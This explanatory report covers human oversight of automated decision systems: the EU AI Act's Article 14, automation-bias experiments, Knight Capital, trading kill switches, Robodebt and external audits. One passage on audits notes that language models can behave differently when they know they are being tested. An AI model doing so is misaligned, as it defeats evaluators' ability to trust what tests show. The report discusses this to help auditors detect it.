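### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

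- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Like the logging duties, Article 14 will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

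The list covers power and understanding but includes little about intentions. Sterz and colleagues also point out that it omits the system's inputs. That is a serious gap in the loan example, where the mistake was in the inputs.

The duty concerning automation bias may be hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that no clear standard defines when an overseer recognises the bias well enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects the system's design and the setting in which people use it, both of which can cause the bias.

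### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose 50 of the lender's 1,000 refusals are wrong because its own rule would have approved those applicants on correct data. An officer reviews all 1,000 refusals, catches 40% of the wrong ones and overturns 5% of the right ones.

wrong refusals corrected = 0.40 × 50 = 20

right refusals overturned = 0.05 × 950 = 47.5

errors after review = 50 − 20 + 47.5 = 77.5

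The officer is eight times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a right one, yet total errors rise from 50 to about 78. There are 19 right refusals for every wrong one, so even a low rate of mistaken overrides produces many errors.

Let e be the share of refusals that are wrong, c the share of wrong refusals the officer catches, and f the share of right refusals the officer overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

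c × e > f × (1 − e), or c / f > (1 − e) / e.

When e is 0.05, c must be more than 19 times f. An officer who catches 40% of the wrong refusals must overturn fewer than 2.1% of the right ones, and one who overturns 5% of the right ones must catch more than 95% of the wrong ones. In other words, more than half of the officer's overrides must be correct, but here only about 30% are.

A more accurate system is harder to improve by review. If 1% of refusals were wrong, review would reduce errors only if c, the share of wrong refusals it corrects, were more than 99 times f, the share of correct refusals it overturns. If 20% were wrong, c would only have to be more than 4 times f, and the same officer would cut errors from 200 to 160 per 1,000 refusals.

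These sums count every error equally. If a wrongful refusal does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a mistaken approval (47.5 / 20), reviewing the original 1,000 refusals is worthwhile even though it increases the number of errors. The lender and its applicants may well disagree about that ratio, since most of the harm from bad loans falls on the lender and most of the harm from wrongful refusals falls on applicants.

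### Experiments on reviewers

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums and decide how much of a loan to repay, then used the results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models left out both characteristics.

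They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had recommendations from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair models than the generic ones. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With a fair model, the preference for women disappeared, and with a generic model, it became a preference for men. The generic models also led to discrimination against Italians. The warning was therefore not enough to prevent discrimination, which is a reason to doubt that making overseers aware of bias will prevent it.

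Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation. Their own preferences also affected their choices, though no more than without AI. The payments were small, averaging €4.40 for the bankers, and real lenders have more at stake and more information.

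Medical studies have found stronger effects. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. In another study the paper cites, radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's predictions, so people can rely on a system too much in one setting and too little in another.

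In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Their accuracy improved overall, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate after wrong advice from the AI. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of those changes may be ordinary variation between two readings.

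The experts had a time limit for half of the images. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct estimates more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. They also relied more on the AI when time was short. Experts with more professional experience relied on it less.

One way to measure such reliance is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

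The weight a person gives to advice can be measured on a scale from zero (ignoring it) to one (adopting it completely). If a loan officer first estimates a 10% chance of default, sees the model's estimate of 19% and settles on 16%, the officer has moved six of the nine percentage points towards the model's estimate, which is a weight of 0.67. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that found an average weight of about 0.3, and a study of general practitioners using AI to assess cancer risk that found 0.54. A high weight is a problem only when the advice is worse than the person's own judgement.

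Explanations have had mixed results as a remedy. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study could see how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, but the generic models still influenced them. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

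### Comparing people, AI and the two together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022–23 showed no clear difference between the combination and the better of the two, and that the combination beat both when the people alone were better than the AI.

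The same researchers have since published a larger analysis, which AI agents carry out and update as new studies appear. The table gives results from both analyses as Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

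Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, draw on 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, but only 171 of the effect sizes allow the second comparison. Results varied widely between studies. The new analysis covers only generative AI and excludes simple predictive models, so the 2024 results, which came mostly from older kinds of AI, apply more closely to the lender's equation.

Explaining the AI's output and dividing the work between people and AI were each associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as exploratory, because studies that used explanations or divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

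*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that such results understate what people and AI can achieve together, because researchers have neglected how people learn from experience. This is plausible, but loan officers get little feedback to learn from, because refused applicants have no repayment outcome. The lender would have to provide feedback itself, for instance by telling officers when a credit agency later corrects a file.

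### Green's critique and the replies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches have the same two flaws.

Most of the evidence suggests people can't do what human oversight policies ask of them. US judges, for example, often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green writes that organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, even though judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

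The other flaw follows from the first. If officials believe that a reviewer will catch mistakes, they may approve a system they would otherwise have rejected, and when it does harm they can blame the reviewer. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the people using it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the companies and the chief responsible because they chose to supply and use the system.

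Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that any planned human review works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after it was approved.

Defenders of human oversight accept much of the evidence but not the conclusion that oversight rules are misguided. Sterz and colleagues reply that nobody can judge whether oversight works without first defining effectiveness, and that people do sometimes catch a system's errors. Green acknowledges, for example, that child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Failures by reviewers who lacked time, information or authority don't show that better-equipped reviewers would fail too.

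Their definition also addresses blame-shifting. If the lender gives an officer 20 seconds per case and no access to the credit file, the officer lacks epistemic access and is not morally responsible for missing a mistake, but the managers who designed the job may be. This moral argument won't necessarily protect the officer from a disciplinary hearing.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Green's criticism concerns people who review individual decisions, while Gaube and colleagues also count as overseers the developers who retrain a model and the compliance officers who enforce the rules. Green's strongest point is about the burden of proof. The lender should have to show that its officers reduce errors before it cites them as a safeguard.

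### Sending selected cases to people

The arithmetic above suggests that a mediocre reviewer can be useful if the group of cases sent to them contains more mistakes.

#### Example – reviewing 100 refusals instead of 1,000

The lender's software compares the address on each credit entry with the address on the application and flags 100 refusals where they differ. These include 25 of the 50 wrong refusals. The same officer corrects 10 of those 25 and overturns about 4 of the 75 correct refusals, so total errors fall from 50 to about 44. Reviewing all 1,000 refusals would have raised the total to about 78.

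This officer reduces errors whenever more than one in nine of the flagged refusals is wrong. The calculation assumes that the officer performs equally well on flagged cases, which may be harder than average. The 25 wrong refusals that the software did not flag remain uncorrected.

Many organisations would instead select cases for review where the model's prediction is uncertain, such as those with scores close to the cutoff. This misses applicants whose scores are well above the cutoff because of a large input error, as does keeping detailed records only for close calls.

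Conformal prediction is a more formal way to identify uncertain cases. The software gives a set of answers instead of a single one, and the set contains the right answer with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. Suppose a lender uses a language model to label transfers on bank statements as debt payments, rent or gifts. The lender tests the model on transfers that staff have already labelled, and finds that it gave the correct label a probability of at least 0.10 in 95% of cases. For each new transfer, the software then keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.10.

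| Transfer | Debt payment | Rent | Gift | Labels kept | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Debt payment | The software |
| B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.47 | Debt payment or gift | A loan officer |

Sterz and colleagues cite research showing that, for certain tasks, people and software were more accurate together when the person could choose only from the software's set. The 95% figure is an average over all transfers, so the software may be wrong more than 5% of the time when its set contains only one label. The figure also depends on new transfers resembling those the lender used for the test.

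Evidence specific to lending is more limited. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concluded from a case study that human judgement is indispensable in credit decisions, particularly ambiguous ones. This supports sending ambiguous cases to people, but a lender would still need to measure whether its own officers decide them better than the software does.

### What override logs can reveal

A log of reviews can show that an officer has never disagreed with the software, spends eight seconds on each file or gives the same reason for every override. It can also show whether officers overturn refusals more often for some groups than for others with the same scores. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend regularly monitoring AI-assisted decisions for bias, because reviewers may introduce it.

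An officer who never disagrees with the algorithm may also create a legal problem. According to guidance Green cites from European data protection authorities and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, an algorithm's decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with it too often. A lender therefore can't avoid the GDPR's restrictions on such decisions by having someone approve them as a formality.

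But the agreement rate does not measure review quality. The table shows four officers who each review the same 1,000 refusals, 50 of which are wrong.

| Officer | Wrong refusals overturned | Right refusals overturned | Agreement with the software | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never disagrees | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50 |
| Makes no mistakes | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Overturns 50 at random | 2.5 on average | 47.5 on average | 95% | 95 on average |
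| Catches 40%, overturns 5% of the rest | 20 | 47.5 | 93% | 77.5 |

The officer who makes no mistakes and the one who picks at random agree with the software equally often. A target such as "override at least 5% of refusals" would not distinguish between them, and it would push the officer who never disagrees to overturn refusals without good reason. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, uses the rate of agreement to measure automation bias but reports participants' accuracy separately.

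Repayment data can test only the refusals that officers overturn. The lender can get more complete evidence by mixing test files with known answers into the officers' ordinary work. An officer who catches 40% of mistakes will usually find 4 to 12 of 20 planted ones. The lender also needs to include correct refusals, and more of them than planted mistakes, because an officer who overturns 2% of correct refusals and one who overturns 5% differ by only about 6 overrides in 200 files.

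The lender should also have officers record their own view before they see the software's result. Green and Sterz et al. both consider this a promising way to reduce the system's influence. The lender could also see whether an officer reached the same conclusion independently or changed their mind after seeing the score, which a log of final decisions can't show. Because officers would have to write something in every case, disagreeing with the software would no longer mean extra paperwork.

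## Automatic limits, shutdown and reversal

Trading software can make more decisions in a second than a person can review in a day, and a benefits agency may recalculate thousands of payments overnight. Operators have to decide in advance what such systems may not do, and use other software to enforce those limits.

### Four kinds of automatic control

Suppose the lender handles 200 applications a day and normally refuses 60 of them.

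| Control | How the lender might use it | What it needs to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Automatic refusals stop after 90 in a day | Every refusal, counted before the letter goes out |
| Staged release | A new version handles 5% of applications for its first ten days | Which version made each decision, and the results of both versions |
| Fallback | A simpler rule takes over when the credit data fail | Whether the data are missing, late or outside their usual range |
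| Shutdown | All automatic decisions stop and applications wait | Whether every server has stopped, and which applications are unfinished |

If a faulty update doubles refusals to 120 a day, the hard limit stops the system about three quarters of the way through the first day, after it has wrongly refused about 45 people. An hourly limit could stop the system sooner, but hourly totals vary more, so it would also stop a sound system more often.

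Small faults don't trip this kind of limit. Suppose the credit agency's faulty matching job caused 120 wrong refusals in 26 days, or about five a day. The daily total normally varies by six or seven by chance. The lender would be more likely to notice the fault if it counted credit-file entries whose address doesn't match the application.

In a staged release, the new version would decide about 100 applications in ten days. The lender would expect around 30 refusals, and the faulty update would produce about 60, which is too large a difference to be due to chance. At most 100 people would have been exposed to the fault.

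A fallback must not depend on the data that failed. If the credit feed breaks down, the lender could approve everyone with a debt-to-income ratio of 0.35 or less and send the rest to loan officers. The full equation would also have approved those in the first group with at most one missed payment. But the fallback would approve people with several missed payments too, many of whom the lender would normally refuse, so it should run only for a short time. The limits may also need substitute data. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, gives the example of a price check that can use the last sale or the previous day's closing price when the best current quote is unavailable.

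### When stopping does harm

ISO/IEC count the side effects of an intervention as part of the "cost of control", along with the time, energy and other resources it uses. These side effects can do more harm than the fault. Suppose a benefits agency discovers that its software has miscalculated 2% of the 100,000 payments due tomorrow. Cancelling the whole run would prevent 2,000 wrong payments but delay 98,000 correct ones, and some recipients would miss their rent.

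For that agency, a safer state is probably to pay everyone the last amount that staff verified and settle the differences later. It can do this only if it has stored those amounts where the faulty software can't overwrite them. The lender should hold applications and tell applicants about the delay rather than refuse everyone. A trading firm that stops abruptly may be left with shares it never meant to own. Because the safe state differs between organisations, each has to choose its own in advance.

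### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker whose trading made up about 10% of the volume in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated its failure, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong. Knight's order router, SMARS, divided customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges.

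In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares already traded for each parent order, but didn't retest Power Peg. Without that count, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight released the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked. The staged release probably revealed few problems, because orders for the new programme were not yet arriving.

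Seven of Knight's eight servers handled the orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that Knight had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades, an average of about 19,000 per parent order. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of some shares and owing $3.15 billion of others, and lost over $460 million.

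Between 8:01 that morning and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when volumes were high.

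The technology team then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too.

| What happened | What could have helped |
|---|---|
| Knight moved the share counter in 2005 | A rule that staff retest any old code they change |
| The technician missed a server | A second person's check, or an automatic comparison of the version on all eight servers |
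| Nobody acted on the emails | An alert sent to someone with the duty and power to respond |
| SMARS sent orders without end | A check comparing orders leaving SMARS with those entering it |
| The account passed its $2 million limit | A link between the limit and the router, so that orders stopped automatically |
| Staff removed the working code | A record of what each server was running, and instructions on when to disconnect |

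The position limit looks like the most valuable of these, because it would have worked without anyone understanding the fault. Knight's positions came to about $6.65 billion, so if they grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million within the first second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

Knight limited the prices of its orders to within 9.5% of the best quote, but the limit didn't apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the opening. Even if it had applied, a price limit would not have stopped SMARS from trading too many shares at ordinary prices.

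In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had already lost nearly $7.5 million by using leftover test data to generate live quotes. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the SMARS case, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

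### Trading rules in the US and the EU

The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, dates from 2010 and applies to brokers that trade directly on exchanges or give customers direct access to them. The EU equivalent for firms that trade by algorithm is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), known as RTS 6.

| Subject | US rule | EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before an order goes out | Credit or capital thresholds for each customer and the whole firm; checks for duplicates and for wrong prices or sizes | Limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages |
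| Stopping | No kill function by name | A kill function that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders |
| Monitoring | A review at least once a year, and annual certification by the chief executive | Real-time alerts within five seconds of an event, and an annual self-assessment |
| Records | A written description of the controls | When each material software change was made, by whom, who approved it and what it was |

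Although the US rule, Rule 15c3-5, doesn't mention a kill function, the SEC faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt SMARS. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026) reports that in June the SEC proposed to rescind two other trading rules and make a small matching change to Rule 15c3-5. Mondaq's *The SEC's New "Innovation Exemption"* describes the rescission as still pending after an SEC order of 17 September 2026.

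Some EU requirements would have been closely relevant to Knight's failure. Firms must set limits on orders, positions and markets before they deploy an algorithm. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated staff member turns it back on. Firms must also test their systems and controls at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Such a test might have revealed the delays in Knight's monitoring tool.

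A firm can't use its kill function to cancel only a faulty algorithm's orders unless it knows which algorithm, trader or client sent each order. The EU rule requires firms to know this. The firm must also be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading. Exchanges need their own kill function for members' orders, according to the EU text published by Better Regulation.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's securities regulator, explains how firms should apply these limits. A hard block stops an order, and traders must not be able to override it or get round it by splitting the order up. A soft block warns the trader at a lower threshold, but the trader may still go ahead. ESMA considers hard blocks mandatory and soft blocks strongly recommended. It suggests retesting when a firm changes a threshold or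 the logic of its kill switch, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested.

A firm can have all the required limits and still set them badly. FINRA's examiners have found firms whose limits were unreasonable for their business, firms that exempted some types of order from their checks, and firms that had no adequate way to restore a limit after raising it for the day.

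### The cost of a sensitive trigger

An obvious response to Knight's losses is to stop trading at the first sign of trouble. Suppose a firm's software checks for trouble every minute of a 390-minute trading day, and each check has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a day is

1 − 0.999³⁹⁰ ≈ 0.32

The trigger would stop a correctly working system on about 81 of the 252 trading days in a year. If a real fault occurs once a year, only about one stop in 82 is justified, and staff will probably learn to restart the system without investigating.

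The firm would need a false-alarm rate near 0.001% per check to have only about one false stop a year, but a trigger that insensitive may miss real faults. Alternatively, the firm could stop only after two alarms in a row, which would happen by chance about once in ten years. Waiting for the second alarm would delay the stop by a minute, and Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

But alarms are rarely independent, because a burst of news can make trading look abnormal for several minutes. If the same number of false alarms comes in runs of five, the original trigger stops the system on about 8% of days instead of 32%. Waiting for a second alarm then helps very little, since nearly every run contains a second alarm. A firm should estimate its false-alarm rate from its own past trading days rather than from the formula.

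Matching the response to the strength of the evidence also helps. The lender could use a low threshold to send new refusals to a loan officer and a much higher one to stop automatic decisions. A limit set far above anything the business normally does, such as a cap on Knight's total position, can be strict without causing many false stops.

### Why restoring the old version is not enough

A kill function cancels unexecuted orders, so it would not have undone any of Knight's 4 million completed trades. Similarly, a lender that reverts to an earlier model changes its future decisions but leaves past refusals in place.

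A rollback can fail to stop further harm. Knight's old code was dangerous because the incoming orders now used its flag for something else. The lender would have a similar problem if version 3.0 of its model counted only payments more than 30 days late, while the current software counts all late payments. The lender has to restore the model, the code that computes the features and the decision rule together, and test the combination on recent applications before using it.

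### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented case of large-scale repair. From 2015 the government used tax records to look for overpaid welfare benefits. The software spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, although entitlement depended on what the person earned in each one. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half appeared to earn A$1,000 every fortnight, which made their honest reports of having no income look false.

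The government lacked records of recipients' income for each fortnight, so it asked recipients to supply them, sometimes for periods years earlier. Many no longer had their payslips. When they couldn't disprove the average income the government had assumed, it used that figure as the basis of a debt. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), Australia's Federal Court put the unlawful claims at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had repaid a total of about A$751 million.

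The government stopped relying on averaged income alone in November 2019 and announced refunds in May 2020. To find the people affected, the payments agency, Services Australia, looked for debts it had calculated wholly or partly from averaged income. It could do this without working out what each person had really owed. The refunds therefore also covered people who may have been overpaid. This was reasonable because the government had no valid evidence that they had been.

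The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found failures that software logs would not have recorded. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal to Cabinet omitted the warning. In 2018 a law firm raised the same problem in draft advice, which the department never had finalised.

Repairing the harm took far longer than causing it. In June 2021, the court approved a settlement that included A$112 million in compensation. The government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in September 2025, almost six years after it stopped using averages alone. Money could not repair all of the harm, and the commission heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

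### The applicants hit by the faulty feed

The lender is better placed than Services Australia was because it stored the inputs to each decision. Once the agency has identified the false entries, the lender can find the 310 decisions that used them, remove the entries and recompute each result with the model and cutoff in use at the time.

| Result of recomputation | People | What the lender should do |
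|---|---|---|
| Approved with or without the false entry | 150 | Correct the stored data |
| Refused, but approved on correct data | 120 | Withdraw the refusal, explain the mistake and offer a new decision |
| Refused with or without the false entry | 40 | Correct the data and send a new explanation |

The applicant in case 48213 is one of the 120. The lender can't send all of them the money, because some will have borrowed elsewhere and others may have lost their jobs since. It should contact them without waiting for complaints, check that they can still afford the loan, and consider compensation for those who paid more elsewhere. Someone who borrowed €5,000 at 14% instead of 9% pays up to €250 more interest in the first year.

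The lender should add each new decision as a separate entry linked to the original refusal, as with corrected credit data. It also needs to remove the false entries from its training data and ask the credit agency which other lenders received them.

All of this depends on the lender discovering the fault while it still has the inputs. If it deletes inputs after six months and learns of the fault in October, it can no longer tell the 120 from anyone else it refused. It would have to offer a new decision to all of the roughly 1,560 people it refused while the faulty job was running.

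## Audits by outsiders

A lender may overlook its own faults, and applicants and regulators have little reason to take its word that it has none. An outside audit gives them another source of information. *Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems* (Aránguiz Villagrán, 2022), a guide for public agencies in Latin America and the Caribbean, follows an international standard in defining an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering evidence and judging how far a system meets certain criteria.

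Auditors often lack criteria to judge a system against. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from four UK regulators, found few specific rules or standards outside highly regulated sectors such as health and aviation. Anyone could set up as an auditor, and without agreed standards an audit could offer advice but no assurance.

### What an auditor can examine

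| Subject of the audit | What the auditor receives | What the auditor does | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | A way to submit applications, or a list of past results | Changes inputs and compares groups | Whether results differ, but often not why |
| Records | Decision records and the files behind them | Replays a sample and traces inputs to their sources | Whether the sampled decisions followed the approved rule on correct data |
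| Model and code | The equation, software, settings and training data | Reads and runs them, and searches for inputs that cause bad results | What the system could do, including in cases that haven't come up yet |
| Organisation | Policies, contracts and interviews with staff | Checks who approved the system and who handles complaints | Whether anyone is able and obliged to fix a fault |

In the loan example, the outputs and the code would both look correct. Only an audit of records would be likely to find that the missed payment belonged to someone else, and only if the auditor traced it back to the phone company. An audit of the organisation might find that the lender's contract with the credit agency has no terms on checking addresses, and this finding would help to prevent the next mistake.

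A different weakness of code audits is that the code an auditor reads may not be the code in use. For example, Bekavac and Mayer could not determine the live ranking weights from the code that X published.

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum describes audits of both outputs and algorithms. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal created 100 automated accounts to see what TikTok would recommend to them. Australia's competition regulator inspected the algorithms of the hotel site Trivago and found that they favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those with the lowest rates. Someone who saw only the search results might have noticed the expensive hotels near the top but been unable to tell why they were there.

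Some regulators can demand data and code by law, but other auditors need permission. Aránguiz Villagrán therefore advises public agencies to get that permission in the contract when they buy a system. The contract should let the agency or a third party audit the system any number of times, and should provide access to the source code and technical documents. Aránguiz Villagrán also recommends an audit at the end of a pilot, before the agency extends the system to everyone, and periodic audits after that.

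### Paired testing

In a paired test, the auditor submits two applications that differ in only one attribute, such as the applicant's first name, and compares the results. The study in which language models acted as loan officers used this design, changing a single sentence about religion.

If a system always gives the same answer to the same application, one pair with different results is enough to show that the attribute mattered. If its answers vary by chance, the auditor needs many pairs. Suppose an auditor submits 500 pairs, each with one application in a man's name and one in a woman's. In 458 pairs, both applications get the same result. In 30 pairs the lender approves only the man, and in 12 it approves only the woman. If the name had no effect, the 42 pairs with different results would split roughly 21 to 21, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would occur less than 1% of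 the time.

The invented lender's equation would pass a paired test because it uses only the debt-to-income ratio and the number of missed payments. The lender could still refuse women more often than men if women in its area had higher debt-to-income ratios. A paired test removes such differences, so the auditor should also compare approval rates among real applicants.

Paired tests of lenders can also be hard to keep secret, because an invented applicant has no credit file. The lender may have to provide a special way to submit one, and would then know that it was being tested.

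### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants in one group and 55% in another. The auditor wants at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting this one (the power). The number of cases needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. Here that gives

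n = 7.84 × (0.2400 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,530.

A lender that receives 200 applications a day, split equally between two groups, would collect enough cases in about 15 days. If the group with the lower approval rate made up only 2% of applicants, this would take more than six months, even though the other group would be much larger.

Pairing reduces the sample size needed because the two applications in each pair are otherwise identical. If the two applications get different results in one pair out of ten, about 310 pairs are enough to detect the same five-percentage-point difference.

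A difference can be statistically clear and still fall within a legal guideline. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio here is 0.55 / 0.60, or 0.92, so the lender would pass regardless of how many cases the auditor collected. If the lender instead approved six of ten applicants in one group and four of ten in the other, the ratio would be 0.67 and the lender would fail, although chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard for discrimination. An auditor should report the ratio, the number of cases and the uncertainty together.

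### What queries alone can miss

An auditor can learn almost everything about a very simple system by submitting applications. If the lender's software returns the score, three well-chosen applications are enough to calculate all three numbers in the equation. If it returns only "approved" or "refused", the auditor can still find the highest ratio it accepts, which is about 0.589 with no missed payments and 0.356 with one.

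Larger systems have too many possible inputs for this. Suppose a rule in the software refuses everyone from one of 10,000 equally common postcodes. An auditor who submits 1,000 random applications has about a 10% chance of including that postcode, and a single refusal would not stand out. Someone reading the code could find the rule in minutes.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that query access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit of an AI system. With access to a model's internal values, an auditor can search more effectively for inputs that make it fail and test what further training would bring out. Documents about how the developer built and tested the model help the auditor decide where to look.

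Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators still often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so Charnock and colleagues propose a common way to describe types and levels of access.

Internal access can help auditors. In the vendor tests by Karvonen and colleagues, detecting a compressed model took far less output when the vendor also supplied some of the model's internal values.

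### Operators that recognise a test

An operator that recognises a test can behave differently during it. The lender could apply a cutoff of 0.25 to applications from the auditor's test account and 0.18 to everyone else's. The auditor's report would then describe the test accurately but not how the lender treats real applicants. The difference can also be unintentional, since loan officers may take more care with files they know an auditor will read.

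Language models can also behave differently when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to earlier work with OpenAI on how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

A lender could treat an auditor's test applications differently from live ones. To guard against this, the auditor can examine live decisions chosen without warning after the lender has made them. The auditor can also have the lender commit to its model and rule beforehand, then check whether test and live applications went through the same version. A zero-knowledge proof could allow this check without revealing the rule.

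#### Example – resubmitting real applications

An auditor takes 200 recent applications from the lender's records and resubmits them through the test account. If 10% of them have scores between 0.18 and 0.25, the test account will approve about 20 applications that the lender refused, which exposes the second cutoff. The lender could hide this cutoff by recognising the resubmitted applications and returning their original decisions. To make them harder to recognise, the auditor can alter each debt ratio by 0.001, which could affect only the closest decisions.

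Unannounced tests can disrupt the service, and an operator may mistake the auditor for an attacker. The auditor can agree in advance with the operator on the permitted methods and a period of several months for the tests, but keep the exact dates secret.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*. Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. As the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates or decide promotions must:

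- have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year
- publish a summary of the latest results on its website
- notify candidates and employees that it uses the tool, and explain what the tool assesses.

Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. But the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors. An employer that gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight could conclude that the law doesn't apply.

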